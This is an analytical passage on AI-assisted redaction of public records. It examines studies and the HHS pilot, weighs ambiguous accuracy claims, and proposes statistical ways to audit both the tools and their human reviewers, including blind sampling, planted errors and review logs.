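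An experiment on simpler material gives some support to the idea that manual additions can cancel out a tool's benefits. In *Transforming Redaction*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid freelancers to redact names, dates, amounts and similar details from three documents totalling 48 pages. People working by hand in Adobe Acrobat redacted 91.4% of the sensitive items in an average of 19.1 minutes. Those using an older machine-learning tool, which required them to select some types of data themselves, redacted 89.5% in 17.7 minutes, and neither difference was statistically significant. People using a newer tool, iDox.ai, redacted 97.1% in 15.8 minutes, a significant improvement on both measures.

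Peng and colleagues suggest that manual selection may have offset the older tool's advantages. That is plausible, but the two tools could have differed in many other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of manual selection. Three of the four researchers worked for Foxit, a software company. The study's accuracy measure counted only the sensitive items that people redacted, so it would not show whether a tool led them to redact harmless text.

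### When bulk acceptance is safe

"Redact All" may seem to be exactly the kind of automation that the analysts resisted. Whether it is depends on how they use it.

Imagine that a private citizen's mobile number appears on each of the 300 pages in a file. The analyst needs to decide only once whether to withhold it, and doing the redaction 300 times adds no further judgment. It does add opportunities for mistakes. If an analyst overlooks each occurrence with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of leaving at least one of n occurrences visible is

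1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

With m at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 95%, and one visible copy discloses the number. In this case, bulk acceptance protects privacy better than 300 separate decisions would, and it saves time.

This is safe only if the reason for withholding applies everywhere the text appears. It usually does for a private mobile number or a Social Security number, but it may not for an official's name if the request covers both meeting minutes and an investigation file. A mistake about the reason also spreads to every occurrence, so if the number turns out to be the agency's public enquiry line, one wrong decision produces 300 over-redactions.

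The analyst also has to check the list before clicking. If the search matches parts of words, a search for "Lee" could bring up Kathleen. The search could also bring up entire blue sentences that mention Lee, unless the analyst has first filtered the list to personal information.

Finally, the tool must have found every occurrence, because "Redact All" accepts only existing suggestions. MITRE added pattern matching to catch phone numbers in slightly unusual formats, but the tool could still miss a number on a scanned page. An ordinary text search for the number after redaction would find some missed copies, but not those that exist only in images.

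Deliberative sentences rarely meet these conditions, since each one differs and its status depends on context. But an analyst could still filter the list to Exemption 5 and accept every suggestion. MITRE's classifier reached a precision of about 73% on the Clinton files, and at that rate more than a quarter of the redactions would be wrong.

MITRE does not seem to have intended this. Its product page, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Assistant*, describes the filters as a way to approve or reject "repeated information" in bulk. But as Branting and colleagues describe it, the button accepts whatever the list displays. MITRE could restrict the button to identical pieces of personal information and show a few words of context around each one. This would keep most of the benefit and prevent the worst misuse.

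Another way to make decisions more consistent is to show related passages together while still requiring a judgment on each. Narvala tested this with 36 crowd workers. Half first judged passages about the same event from different documents, then judged the full documents with their earlier decisions visible. The other half reviewed the same documents one by one, grouped by general subject. Balanced accuracy on the documents was 0.76 with the linked passages and 0.65 without them, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048).

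Narvala also reports that the first group read 26% more words a minute, but this figure counts the linked passages twice because people saw them twice. Time per document was only 6% lower, which could easily be chance. Reviewing the linked passages therefore seems to have improved accuracy without taking extra time. For text that needs judgment, this looks better than bulk acceptance, though nobody has compared the two.

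### Trials of the tool and other work with staff

Branting and colleagues did not report error rates, how often analysts overrode the tool, or how long redaction took with and without it. They left a formal test like the Glasgow experiment to future work. They expected a benefit because their classifier had a higher balanced accuracy than the imperfect classifier in Glasgow, which scored 0.7. This is weak evidence, since the Glasgow task and interface were very different. The paper's conclusion that such a system "can improve analysts' speed, accuracy, and consistency" is still a hypothesis.

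Several federal agencies were testing the tool by the time the paper appeared in 2023. MITRE's *Searching for Solutions* mentions positive early feedback and says that sponsors called the tool "a potential game-changer" after seeing a demonstration. MITRE does not appear to have published results from the trials, and its product page still describes the tool as an advanced prototype.

MITRE's *Some U.S. Government Agencies Are Testing out AI* quotes Bradford Brown, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that "humans are still going to have to make the decisions." The interface requires analysts to make the decisions, but clicking "Redact All" counts as one even if the analyst has read none of the suggestions.

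Other public bodies have involved their staff in designing tools but have published little about how well the tools work for them. The US State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), a set of slides, describes weekly interviews with freedom-of-information teams and user testing for a "360 FOIA Matching Tool" but gives no usability results. Arizona State University's *Records Redaction Assistant* describes a prototype that lets Tucson police records staff upload documents and review suggested redactions.

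A British study helps show which problems staff want software to solve. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 authorities asking how they redact documents. Thirty replied, but only one used an AI tool for redaction and only four described their difficulties in detail.

One health trust complained of repetitive work, software crashes and inconsistent redactions by different staff. Queen Mary University of London said it was hard to stay consistent across very large numbers of pages. Careful bulk acceptance could help with the repetition and inconsistency. The Northern Ireland ambulance service also mentioned handwritten documents. The published version of the FOIA Assistant would probably have offered no suggestions for these.

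## What agencies report about the tools in use and the people who check them

In November 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described a system that does the first review of a record. According to the *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's name for AI), the software finds duplicates, helps decide which records are responsive and proposes redactions with a reason for each. Analysts then do a second review, and HHS states that they review and approve every suggestion.

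In HHS's main example, the system processed 1,102 documents with 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes and applied 148,813 redactions, or about 11 a page and five a second. HHS adds that "in the pages manually reviewed" the system left no name, personal address or identifying number unredacted, and that the records submitted for its review have so far had an error rate below 5%.

The system is clearly fast. But the HHS overview doesn't say how many pages people read, what HHS counts as an error, or whether HHS checked for over-redaction. Readers would need these details to judge how much weight to give the analysts' approval.

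### The time it would take to check

Checking all 148,813 redactions at five seconds each would take one analyst about 207 hours, or five working weeks. Five seconds is enough to confirm a phone number but far too little to decide whether a paragraph is deliberative.

Many of the redactions are probably repeats, which an analyst could safely decide together. If each private name or number appeared ten times on average, and the analyst decided once for each, the checking would fall to about 21 hours. Neither figure includes reading the unmarked text, where the missed exemptions are. If a page averages 300 words, and the analyst reads about 237 words a minute, the estimated speed of the Glasgow participants who had suggestions, one pass through the file would take about 276 hours. HHS contrasts the system's single day with "voluminous reviewer-days" of manual work, but leaves the analysts'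 time out of the comparison.

The phrase "in the pages manually reviewed" suggests that people read only some of the pages, which seems to conflict with the statement that analysts review every suggestion. The example may have been a speed test whose output nobody intended to release, since HHS calls its next example "a separate test". Or analysts may approve some suggestions from a list without opening the page.

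The number of pages sampled matters a good deal. If HHS had picked 100 pages at random and found no missed identifier, as many as 390 or so of the 13,089 pages could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 pages, the limit would fall to about 40. Sampling takes little work and gives such a limit, provided that the agency publishes how many pages it read and how it chose them.

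The claim about identifiers is also narrow. It doesn't cover trade secrets or deliberative text, although HHS says the system proposes redactions for commercial information too. Taken literally, the claim is a little worrying, because the law often requires agencies to release officials' names, and a system that left no name unredacted would redact too much. HHS presumably meant exempt names, but a system that redacted every name would also meet that standard, and much of the reviewer's job is telling exempt names from those that must be released.

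The other examples concern speed. The system processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes. HHS claims "maximum accuracy around the clock" but gives no accuracy figure. The system reviewed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in 2 minutes and 29 seconds, and another of 231,457 cells in "a few days". At the first spreadsheet's pace, the second would have taken about 33 minutes. Some cells held narratives of more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference. The few days may instead include human checking, which would make this the most realistic timing in the document.

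### What an error rate below 5% could mean

HHS reports the error rate for all records submitted so far, not for the 13,089-page file alone. Applying 5% to that file shows how much the result depends on how the error rate is defined.

| What the 5% might be a share of | What it would mean in the 13,089-page file |
|---|---|
| All redactions made | About 7,400 over-redactions |
| Everything that should have been redacted | About 7,800 missed exemptions, if every redaction made was right |
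| Pages, counting any page with an error | About 650 pages, each with one error or many |
| Documents, counting any document with an error | About 55 documents |

HHS is less likely to count errors per word, but that definition would make the standard almost meaningless. On a 300-word page needing 11 one-word redactions, a system that redacted nothing would have an error rate under 4%.

An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on a few people. Chen cites research by Mansfield and colleagues, who found that software for masking personal information missed more names associated with Black and with Asian or Pacific Islander people. Suppose a tool misses 30% of one group's names and 2% of all other names. If that group accounts for one in ten names in a file, the tool's overall miss rate would be 4.8%, which is within the standard.

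The reported error rate also depends on who found the errors. If the analysts counted them while working with the suggestions on screen, the figure would leave out every error they missed. For example, reviewers who noticed 40% of the errors would report a true rate of 12% as 4.8%. HHS may have used a better method, such as having a second person redact the same pages from scratch, but then it would have a strong reason to describe it.

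The error rate below 5% may not measure the software alone. HHS does not name the supplier in the overview, but the description closely matches a system that the Office of the Secretary, the department's central office, has been piloting from a small company called Anata. HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026), the privacy assessment of Anata's system, describes "legal review personnel" who evaluate and edit the suggestions and prepare records for HHS to review. HHS staff then make the final decision about release. Anata's contractor staff also have review duties. If records pass through these reviewers before HHS counts the errors, the rate includes the effect of their work, and the software alone may do worse.

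### How HHS chose the system and what it promised to check

HHS bought the pilot without competition. In a notice posted on 23 September 2025, HHS (2025) gave other suppliers a week to respond and said that the backlog and the risk of lawsuits ruled out "even limited competition". It acknowledged that nobody had successfully deployed the system in a similar federal setting. It cited private-sector use and demonstrations in which, it said, the software outperformed manual review and simpler tools. HigherGov's *FOIA Backlog Reduction Pilot* (2025), a contract record, gives the price as $3,678,300 for seven months, ending in April 2026. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reports that HHS was still testing AI in this work at the end of November.

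An agency can properly pilot an unproven tool, since a pilot is meant to find out whether the tool works. In its 2026 Chief FOIA Officer report, the annual account that agencies give the Department of Justice, HHS promised that its pilot would include validation testing for accuracy, consistency and the reliability of the suggested exemptions, along with clear records of how staff evaluate the suggestions and reach final decisions. These are sensible things to measure, but an unexplained "<5%" is a poor substitute for the results.

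In the same report, the Department of Justice asked agencies to estimate, if possible, the time and money that automation had saved. HHS described its tools but gave no estimate.

Agencies publish even less about training. All users of Anata's system get the department's standard security and privacy training, then training on the system's procedures and how to use the application. Contractor staff get further guidance on their review work. The privacy assessment doesn't mention teaching reviewers to recognise wrong suggestions or warning them about over-reliance. The reviewers may well know the law thoroughly, but Sandia staff who also knew it thoroughly did worse when a tool was wrong.

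### More requests, fewer people

HHS has good reasons to want help. It received about 55,000 requests in fiscal 2025, 66% more than four years earlier, and its backlog grew by 65% in one year. It processed 47,489 requests, slightly more than the year before but about 7,500 fewer than it received. The average simple request took nearly 50 working days, up from 24.

HHS attributes the growth mainly to the number of requests, their complexity and litigation. Many requesters now ask for all messages containing particular political terms, and these searches can return thousands of pages that someone has to read line by line. The Office of the Secretary, which runs the pilot, was also defending more than 100 lawsuits and produced about 60,000 pages for them. At the speed HHS reports, the system could process that many pages in about 26 hours, so human checking would almost immediately become the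 slowest step.

Staff dismissals, covered in NPR's *HHS guts the teams that fulfill public records requests for health agencies*, have added to the pressure. Jason Baron, who labelled the Clinton files, told NPR that firing these staff would only lead to more litigation and stricter scrutiny by judges. The Office of the Secretary has since taken over public records work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two other agencies.

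The department's Medicare agency, CMS, receives nearly 60% of all HHS requests and is building a separate AI tool for Exemptions 4, 6 and 7(C). It planned to start usability testing with analysts in early fiscal 2026. HHS reports that a furlough at the beginning of that year left CMS with little more than two junior staff, which probably hindered the testing.

For 2026, HHS set itself targets of processing at least 8% more requests and cutting the backlog by at least 5%. The two don't fit together unless fewer requests arrive. An 8% increase would bring the total to about 51,300, still some 3,700 short of the 2025 intake. To meet the backlog target with the same intake, staff would have to process roughly 18% more. Both targets count finished requests. Neither rewards an analyst for spending an extra hour on unmarked pages, and HHS has set no published target for errors caught. (It does aim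 to give advanced training to 90% of its freedom-of-information staff.)

AI is adding to agencies' work as well as speeding it up. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarises an investigation into companies that collect government records to produce sales leads. Two of them each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third claims to send 10,000 a day. David Cuillier, a freedom-of-information researcher at the University of Florida, estimated that at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July were written partly or wholly with AI, up from almost none before 2025.

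### Other agencies, and the argument about secrecy

On 26 September 2026 the *Washington Post* published an investigation into federal plans to automate redaction. As Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarises it, Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, and the Department of Justice uses tools from a company called Veritone. The health department is developing one called FRED with a contractor that the account does not name. Employees still review the recommendations, and AI's share of the work will gradually grow. (The Defense Department has been looking too: the Department of Defense's *AI-Assisted Redaction System Development* (2026) is a notice from May seeking help to build and train redaction tools.)

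FRED may well be the Anata pilot. Both are health department redaction tools involving an outside contractor, and the timing fits. However, HHS does not use the name in its overview, its privacy assessment or the procurement notice, and CMS has its own project. It would be unwise to apply the pilot's figures to FRED until HHS confirms that they are the same tool.

Officials expect AI to "significantly reduce" processing times. Cuillier told the *Post* that it could instead become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

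Critics sometimes underrate the officials' case. A journalist who receives a record two years late may have no use for it, so delay can be much like withholding. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, makes this complaint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. He reports that the Department of Education averaged 171 days to process a simple request, that the federal backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that many reporters no longer use the law for work with a deadline shorter than a book's. Many requesters would gladly accept a few extra blacked-out sentences if a tool got them the records in a month.

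Critics fear that a tool will withhold too much if it is trained on the decisions of an agency that does. MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA* quotes Marshall on this risk, which applies to systems already in use. The State Department used its reviewers' past decisions to train a model to declassify diplomatic cables. HHS wrote in its procurement notice that Anata's system was trained on HHS-specific records, but did not explain whether these included past redactions. A tool that learned to withhold too much would score well against the agency's own decisions because it repeated the agency's mistakes, and a reviewer from the same office might not notice them.

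Faster review does not solve this problem and could make it worse by producing doubtful redactions more quickly than anyone can challenge them. But the disagreement is at least partly about facts that an agency could collect. Marshall proposes testing whether a given use of AI gets as much non-exempt information as possible to the public as quickly as possible. This requires measuring delay and over-redaction together, while agencies have so far mostly published figures on speed.

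No one outside the agencies seems to require such a test either. In 2024 a subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee asked the Department of Justice to issue guidance on AI in this work. Marshall, who served on it, wrote in September 2026 that the department had not done so. The White House budget office requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI but does not presume that freedom-of-information processing is high-impact, which Marshall considers a mistake. HHS has put two of its nearly 450 AI uses in that category, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, so its redaction pilot is unlikely to be one of them.

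### How common the tools are

Counting the agencies that use AI is difficult because the term is so broad. For MuckRock's review, volunteers read more than a hundred Chief FOIA Officer reports from 2023 and 2024. In these reports, agencies answered a new question about whether they used any technology, such as machine learning or technology-assisted review, to automate processing records.

The most common kind of tool was e-discovery software, which lawyers have used for years to search large collections of documents, remove duplicates and sort what remains. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told MuckRock that agencies were using the term AI very broadly in applying it to these products. Agencies with the same software may also have different features, depending on what they pay for. Only a few agencies described anything closer to a redaction assistant. The National Archives,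 for example, was testing a system meant to find records and redact them automatically, though budget constraints had held back its work.

An agency that says it uses AI and has a person check the results could be describing either duplicate detection or redaction. The distinction matters because a reviewer who overlooks a duplicate wastes a little time, but one who accepts a wrong redaction withholds a public record.

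HHS's 2026 answer to the same question has this problem. It lists e-discovery software at the Food and Drug Administration, the language-model pilot, and a video tool at the National Institutes of Health that tracks and blurs a face throughout a recording. The answer does show that, since MuckRock's review, a large department has moved from sorting documents to having a model propose the exemptions. One department's report cannot show how far others have followed, but the purchases in the *Post* investigation suggest a similar change elsewhere.

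In the UK, Chen's October 2024 survey found much less activity. Although the authorities had a legal duty to answer, 14 of the 44 either never responded or refused on grounds of cost.

| Sector | Authorities asked | Replied | Held no redaction policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health trusts | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Central government bodies | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Research universities | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| All | 44 | 30 | 15 |

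The one authority with an AI tool was still introducing it. The tool, Smartbox.ai, looks for personal information and proposes redactions, and a member of staff then reviews both the documents and the proposals. If staff read the full documents, this is a better check than only approving the proposed redactions. The authority did not report how long the review takes or how often it leads to changes.

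One in 30 is a shaky estimate of use across the UK. Even if Chen had drawn the authorities at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 17%. The sample was not random, and more than half of the replies came from universities. Six of the ten central government bodies, which handle the most politically sensitive records, gave no usable answer. The survey is also two years old, and language models have improved quickly since then.

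The answers about training are probably the more lasting result. Six authorities reported some redaction training, seven said they had none, and 17 said they held no such information. Most of the training they described was in-house or on the job. The University of Nottingham said its mandatory courses cover how to identify sensitive information, but it has no specific training in redaction.

Chen treats "information not held" as a sign that an authority has no formal policy or training. That seems fair for policies, which an office would normally write down, but a good supervisor may train people for years without leaving a record. Still, an authority with no written standard would struggle to check a tool, because when a reviewer overrode a suggestion, it could compare the decision only with another reviewer's opinion.

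British law gives requesters an unusual reason to want these tools. An authority can refuse a request that would be excessively burdensome to answer, and Chen cites a tribunal case in which Salford City Council successfully relied on the amount of redaction involved. Software that made redaction quick would weaken that argument, so a requester who would otherwise have received nothing might get most of a file. That would be a benefit even if some of the redactions were wrong.

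A tool that is accurate on one kind of record may not be accurate on others. Chen also cites an evaluation by El-Hayek and colleagues of four open-source tools for removing identifying details from Australian family doctors' notes. They judged none of the tools suitable for immediate use, and the best had a recall of 67%. These tools are much simpler than current language models, but health trusts hold many records of this kind, and nobody could have predicted the problem from a supplier's results on tidy office documents.

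### Mistakes that a reviewer approved

None of the three sources, Yildirim's account of the *Post* investigation, MuckRock's review and HHS's overview, identifies a release in which a reviewer let an AI tool's mistake through. The nearest example is the release of the Epstein files. Yildirim notes that Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" in them, and that other passages exposed information about victims, but presents no evidence that AI caused either problem.

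We can't conclude much from this absence, because the redaction failures that become famous are usually ones that a reader can uncover from the file. Chen mentions hidden metadata, ineffective PDF tools and marker pen that did not fully cover the text. Readers can't identify a wrong AI suggestion this way. A released page that shows a patient's name looks the same whether the tool missed the name, a reviewer dismissed a correct flag, or the office did not use AI at all. Wrongful redactions are even harder to trace, and US agencies do not have to disclose whether software proposed them.

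HHS itself may have evidence of how reviewers use the tool's suggestions. Anata's system logs its suggestions and the reviewers' actions, sometimes including the exact text that was redacted. It also records about 10% of user sessions so developers can replay them to diagnose faults. HHS could probably use these records to work out how often reviewers changed a suggestion and whether they opened pages that had no suggestions. For a known leak, the logs should show whether the tool flagged the text and someone cleared the flag.

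Outsiders would have trouble getting HHS's logs. A journalist could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the detailed logs contain the text that HHS withheld. HHS could also argue that a draft redaction is predecisional and deliberative, and therefore covered by Exemption 5. A second set of logs, which HHS sends to its security monitoring systems, records actions without the redacted text and would be easier to release.

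Slow appeals are another obstacle, because HHS keeps the detailed logs for 18 months. Its backlog of appeals is almost three times the number it receives in a year, and in fiscal 2025 it decided only 214, down from 357. Those figures imply roughly 900 appeals waiting, or more than four years of work at the 2025 pace. Unless HHS preserves the logs for disputed requests, many will be gone before anyone reconsiders the redactions. HHS keeps ordinary case files for at least six years, so an appeals officer could still see that a redaction was wrong, but perhaps not whether the analyst chose it or accepted it from the tool.

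## Ways to check the tool and the reviewer independently

Agencies' existing second-level review is a poor way to measure how many mistakes the office makes. The second reviewer sees the first reviewer's redactions, and perhaps the AI's suggestions, so whatever misled the first reviewer can mislead the second too. Seniority probably gives little protection, since wrong suggestions misled even Sandia's trained staff.

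Suppose that one reviewer finds 80 exempt passages in a file. A second reviewer, working from a clean copy, finds 75, and 60 of these are among the first reviewer's 80. The second reviewer therefore found 75% of the passages on the first list. If that is also their success rate on the whole file, the file contains about 100 exempt passages:

80 × 75 / 60 = 100

Together they found 95, so an estimated five are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, since a passage that is hard for one person to spot tends to be hard for the other. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

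If the second reviewer had seen the first reviewer's redactions and approved them all, the two lists would be identical. The same calculation would then give a total of 80 exempt passages and no misses, even though another 20 would go to the requester unredacted.

### Reviewing a random sample blind

In a blind re-review, the agency picks passages at random from finished files and gives them to a qualified person. That person sees the whole document and the request, but no highlights, exemption codes or earlier decisions. The agency then compares the two sets of decisions. Hiding the first reviewer's name is not enough if the tool's highlights are still visible.

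*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a two-pass version of this for litigation. The checker first decides without seeing the original decisions, then sees them, reconsiders any that conflict and logs every change. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells the document-review tool that Keeling and colleagues tested.

The second pass lets checkers correct their own mistakes, but it can only lower the measured error rate. Checkers reconsider only the disagreements, so they never revisit passages that both people got wrong. If a checker disagrees with 40 decisions out of 400 and then changes their mind on 25, the measured error rate falls from 10% to just under 4%. An agency should publish both rates. Better still, a third person could settle the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the tool and its reviewer.

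Reviewers inevitably disagree on some passages. Working without a tool, the two lawyers who labelled the K2 batch of the Clinton files differed on 75 of 447 paragraphs, or 17%. If an agency found that its tool and a reviewer disagreed on 17% of deliberative passages, it would need to have two people review some of the same passages blind, and count how often they disagreed, to know whether the tool was doing badly.

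The check mainly takes skilled people's time. At two minutes a passage, 400 passages would take about 13 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. This is manageable because a sample's precision depends almost entirely on its own size rather than the collection's, so a sample of 400 could cover one large request or a year's releases.

### Sampling released text and redactions separately

A sample of released text shows how often the office misses exemptions, and a sample of redactions shows how often it withholds too much. Reporting these two error rates separately would be far more useful than the single error rate HHS reports.

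The earlier hypothetical request, in which 2,500 of 10,000 sentences are exempt, shows what an agency could expect to find. All four hypothetical reviewers used the same tool.

| Reviewer | Leaks in 300 released sentences | Over-redactions in 300 redacted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 16 | 90 |
| Hurried | 11 | 51 |
| Careful | 3 | 21 |
| Careful but overconfident | 11 | 23 |

The hurried and overconfident reviewers leak at the same rate for different reasons. The hurried reviewer overlooks text that the tool left unmarked, while the overconfident reviewer mostly leaks sentences that the tool correctly flagged but the reviewer cleared. Sampling only unmarked text would miss those sentences, so the agency should also sample cleared flags. This is efficient because errors are concentrated there. Of the about 940 flags that the overconfident reviewer cleared, more than a fifth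 were correct.

When a sample contains no errors at all, a simple rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If a share p of the released passages are leaks, the chance that n random passages are all clean is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of passages contained errors, a random sample of 300 would have just under a 5% chance of containing none. So if a sample of 300 shows no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit for an error-free sample of n passages is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 2% for a sample of 150 and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000.

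The rule works only if the passages come from across the collection, because the agency can learn little about the other pages from 300 neighbouring sentences on 20 pages. The agency must also fix the sample size in advance and accept the result. If it finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the agency can't bring it back down by drawing new samples until one has no errors.

The rule also assumes that the checker spots every error. If the checker spots only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). Baron, working alone, marked 74% of the K2 paragraphs that the two lawyers later agreed were exempt. If a checker with that detection rate found no errors in 300 passages, the limit would be about 1.4%.

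Even a true rate of 1% may mean that the agency missed much of the exempt text. In a release of 100,000 sentences, that rate means 1,000 leaks, and if the agency correctly redacted only 1,000 other sentences, it missed half of the exempt text. Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar warning about elusion, the litigation term for the share of discarded documents that were in fact responsive. In their example, 100,000 of a million documents are responsive, elusion is 5%, and the review has found only 55% of the responsive documents.

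Measuring recall also takes a large sample when exempt text is rare. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes 385 responsive documents, although lawyers often quote 385 as the size of the whole sample. An agency would likewise need 385 exempt passages in its sample. If 8% of the text were exempt, as in one batch of the Clinton files, it would have to sample about 4,800 passages to find that many.

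Redactions need sorting by exemption before anyone samples them. If 95% of a file's redactions are names and numbers and the rest are deliberative passages, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 deliberative passages, too few to draw firm conclusions about the hardest decisions.

### What agencies can borrow from litigation

Lawyers took up this kind of checking partly because their impressions of their own work had proved unreliable. Ahmadia and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Blair and Maron in 1985, in which experienced legal staff believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents but were actually finding about 20%. People can also miss relevant documents when they read everything. In one study that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. In another, by Omrani and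 colleagues, people found about 55% and a generative AI system found 96%.

Several litigation practices would suit an agency. Ahmadia and colleagues advise writing a plan before the review starts, stating what the team will measure and what result will trigger more work. They would test a generative tool on roughly 1,000 random documents before running it on the rest, and test again if the instructions, the model or the documents change substantially. For an agency, starting on another official's files could count as a substantial change in the documents, since the early classifiers did much worse on a new person's records. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend sampling both the tool's output and the final result, because people may have changed the tool's decisions in between.

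The standard of success used in lawsuits is harder to apply to freedom-of-information review. A party to a lawsuit has to make a reasonable search, proportionate to the needs of the case, and can miss some relevant documents without doing anything wrong, but an agency that protected only 90% of the informants named in a file would have failed badly. Sampling cannot rule out such rare, serious errors. To show that no more than one released passage in 100,000 is a leak, an agency would need to sample about 300,000 released passages and find no leaks.

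For the most dangerous information, an agency should instead search the finished release for every name and number it knows it must protect. Someone should also read in full any record that could put a person at risk. An agency is unlikely to get back a record that a journalist has published, whereas a litigant who hands over a privileged document by mistake can often recover it under court rules.

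In litigation, the opposing party also has the money and motive to challenge a weak process. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA's Future*, observe that in hundreds of reported decisions on software-assisted review, parties rarely asked for a hearing on whether the algorithm was fair and complete. They find this somewhat reassuring for the use of AI in freedom-of-information requests. It may equally mean that opposing lawyers agreed on the checks between themselves, which a requester normally has no chance to do.

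### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch the tool's mistakes by planting errors in its suggestions. Staff take passages whose correct treatment is already settled, then hide a correct flag in some and add a wrong flag in others. They mix these passages into ordinary work and count how many of the errors reviewers correct. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. No agency appears to have published such a test of its freedom-of-information reviewers.

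Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but with so few errors it could easily be higher or lower. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

(c + z²/2n ± z × √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here c is the observed catch rate (0.4), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. With 80 caught out of 200, it would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

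The overall rate can also conceal the most important result. The 20 catches might be 17 of 25 wrong flags and only 3 of 25 hidden flags. Those reviewers would be fairly good at preventing over-redaction but very poor at finding missed exemptions. An agency should therefore plant enough errors of each kind to report separate catch rates.

Planted errors are especially useful for interpreting a low override rate. Suppose two offices each process 10,000 suggestions and override 200, and every overridden suggestion was wrong.

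| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | about 210 | 1,250 |
| Share the reviewers catch | 95% | 16% |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Errors left | about 10 | 1,050 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 47 or 48 | 8 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%, and only the planted errors show which has a problem. The same errors can be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If reviewers make v correct overrides and catch a share c of planted errors, the tool made about v/c errors, and v/c − v of them got through. With 200 correct overrides and a catch rate of 40%, about 300 errors remain. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, that number could be from roughly 170 to 520.

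Planting errors to test reviewers works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as the tool's own. The safest source is mistakes the tool made on closed requests, with the right answers settled by blind review. Made-up errors may be too obvious, and too many planted errors may make reviewers more suspicious than usual.

The test also needs some suggestions known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would catch all the planted errors. The Glasgow participants overrode about a fifth of the suggestions from a perfect classifier.

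Errors planted in live work could release private information if nobody removes them. An agency could avoid this risk by testing on copies of closed requests, though reviewers might guess that the work was a test. If it used live requests instead, the software would have to restore the correct redactions before anyone could send the file.

Staff may resent being tested in secret, so an agency should tell them that it runs tests, but not which passages it uses. Knowing about the tests will probably make them more careful, so the measured catch rate will apply only while testing continues. Planted errors could also provide the feedback that this work normally lacks. If the software alerted reviewers as soon as they missed one, an agency could find out whether feedback helps without the payments that accompanied it in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

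### Using logs of time, overrides and reasons

Logs are the easiest evidence to obtain, since many tools collect them anyway. They are most useful for identifying review that cannot have been careful. A 25-word sentence takes about six seconds to read at the Glasgow participants' estimated speed. An analyst who approved 400 different deliberative sentences in ten minutes, or one every 1.5 seconds, did not read them properly. A log can also show that nobody opened a page, or that someone accepted a whole list with one click.

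A long review time in the log doesn't prove that an analyst reviewed the page carefully. The analyst may have left the page open while doing something else, or may have known about the timer and waited before clicking. Fast approval is also sometimes right, such as when the same phone number appears 300 times. Timing data is probably most useful for deciding where to take extra blind samples.

Written reasons have similar limits. If a reviewer's reasons always match the tool's word for word, the reviewer probably added little thought, although the tool may have been right each time. Reasons for overrides are more informative because the reviewer has to write them. If several reviewers keep rejecting the tool's flags on letters from outside groups, for instance, the tool has a specific fault for the supplier to fix.

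A minimum override rate would be a bad way to keep reviewers from agreeing with the tool too often, though managers may be tempted to set one. Reviewers could meet it by rejecting suggestions at random, and if the tool were good, most of those rejections would be mistakes. The concern about too much agreement is still reasonable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance warns against agreeing with an algorithm too often, in which case the decisions may count as solely automated.

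### Appeals and courts

An appeal can expose a wrong redaction that everyone in the original office accepted. It requires little from the agency beyond the staff time it must spend on appeals anyway, because requesters raise the complaints. But appeals reveal very few missed exemptions, and the redactions that people contest are not a random sample, so if an appeals office reversed 30% of them, it would not follow that 30% of all redactions were wrong.

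Appeals officers could still provide good evidence if they decided from a clean copy before seeing the original redactions and the tool's reasons, because each appeal would then also be a blind re-review. The 214 appeals that HHS decided in fiscal 2025 would have been a useful sample of its contested decisions.

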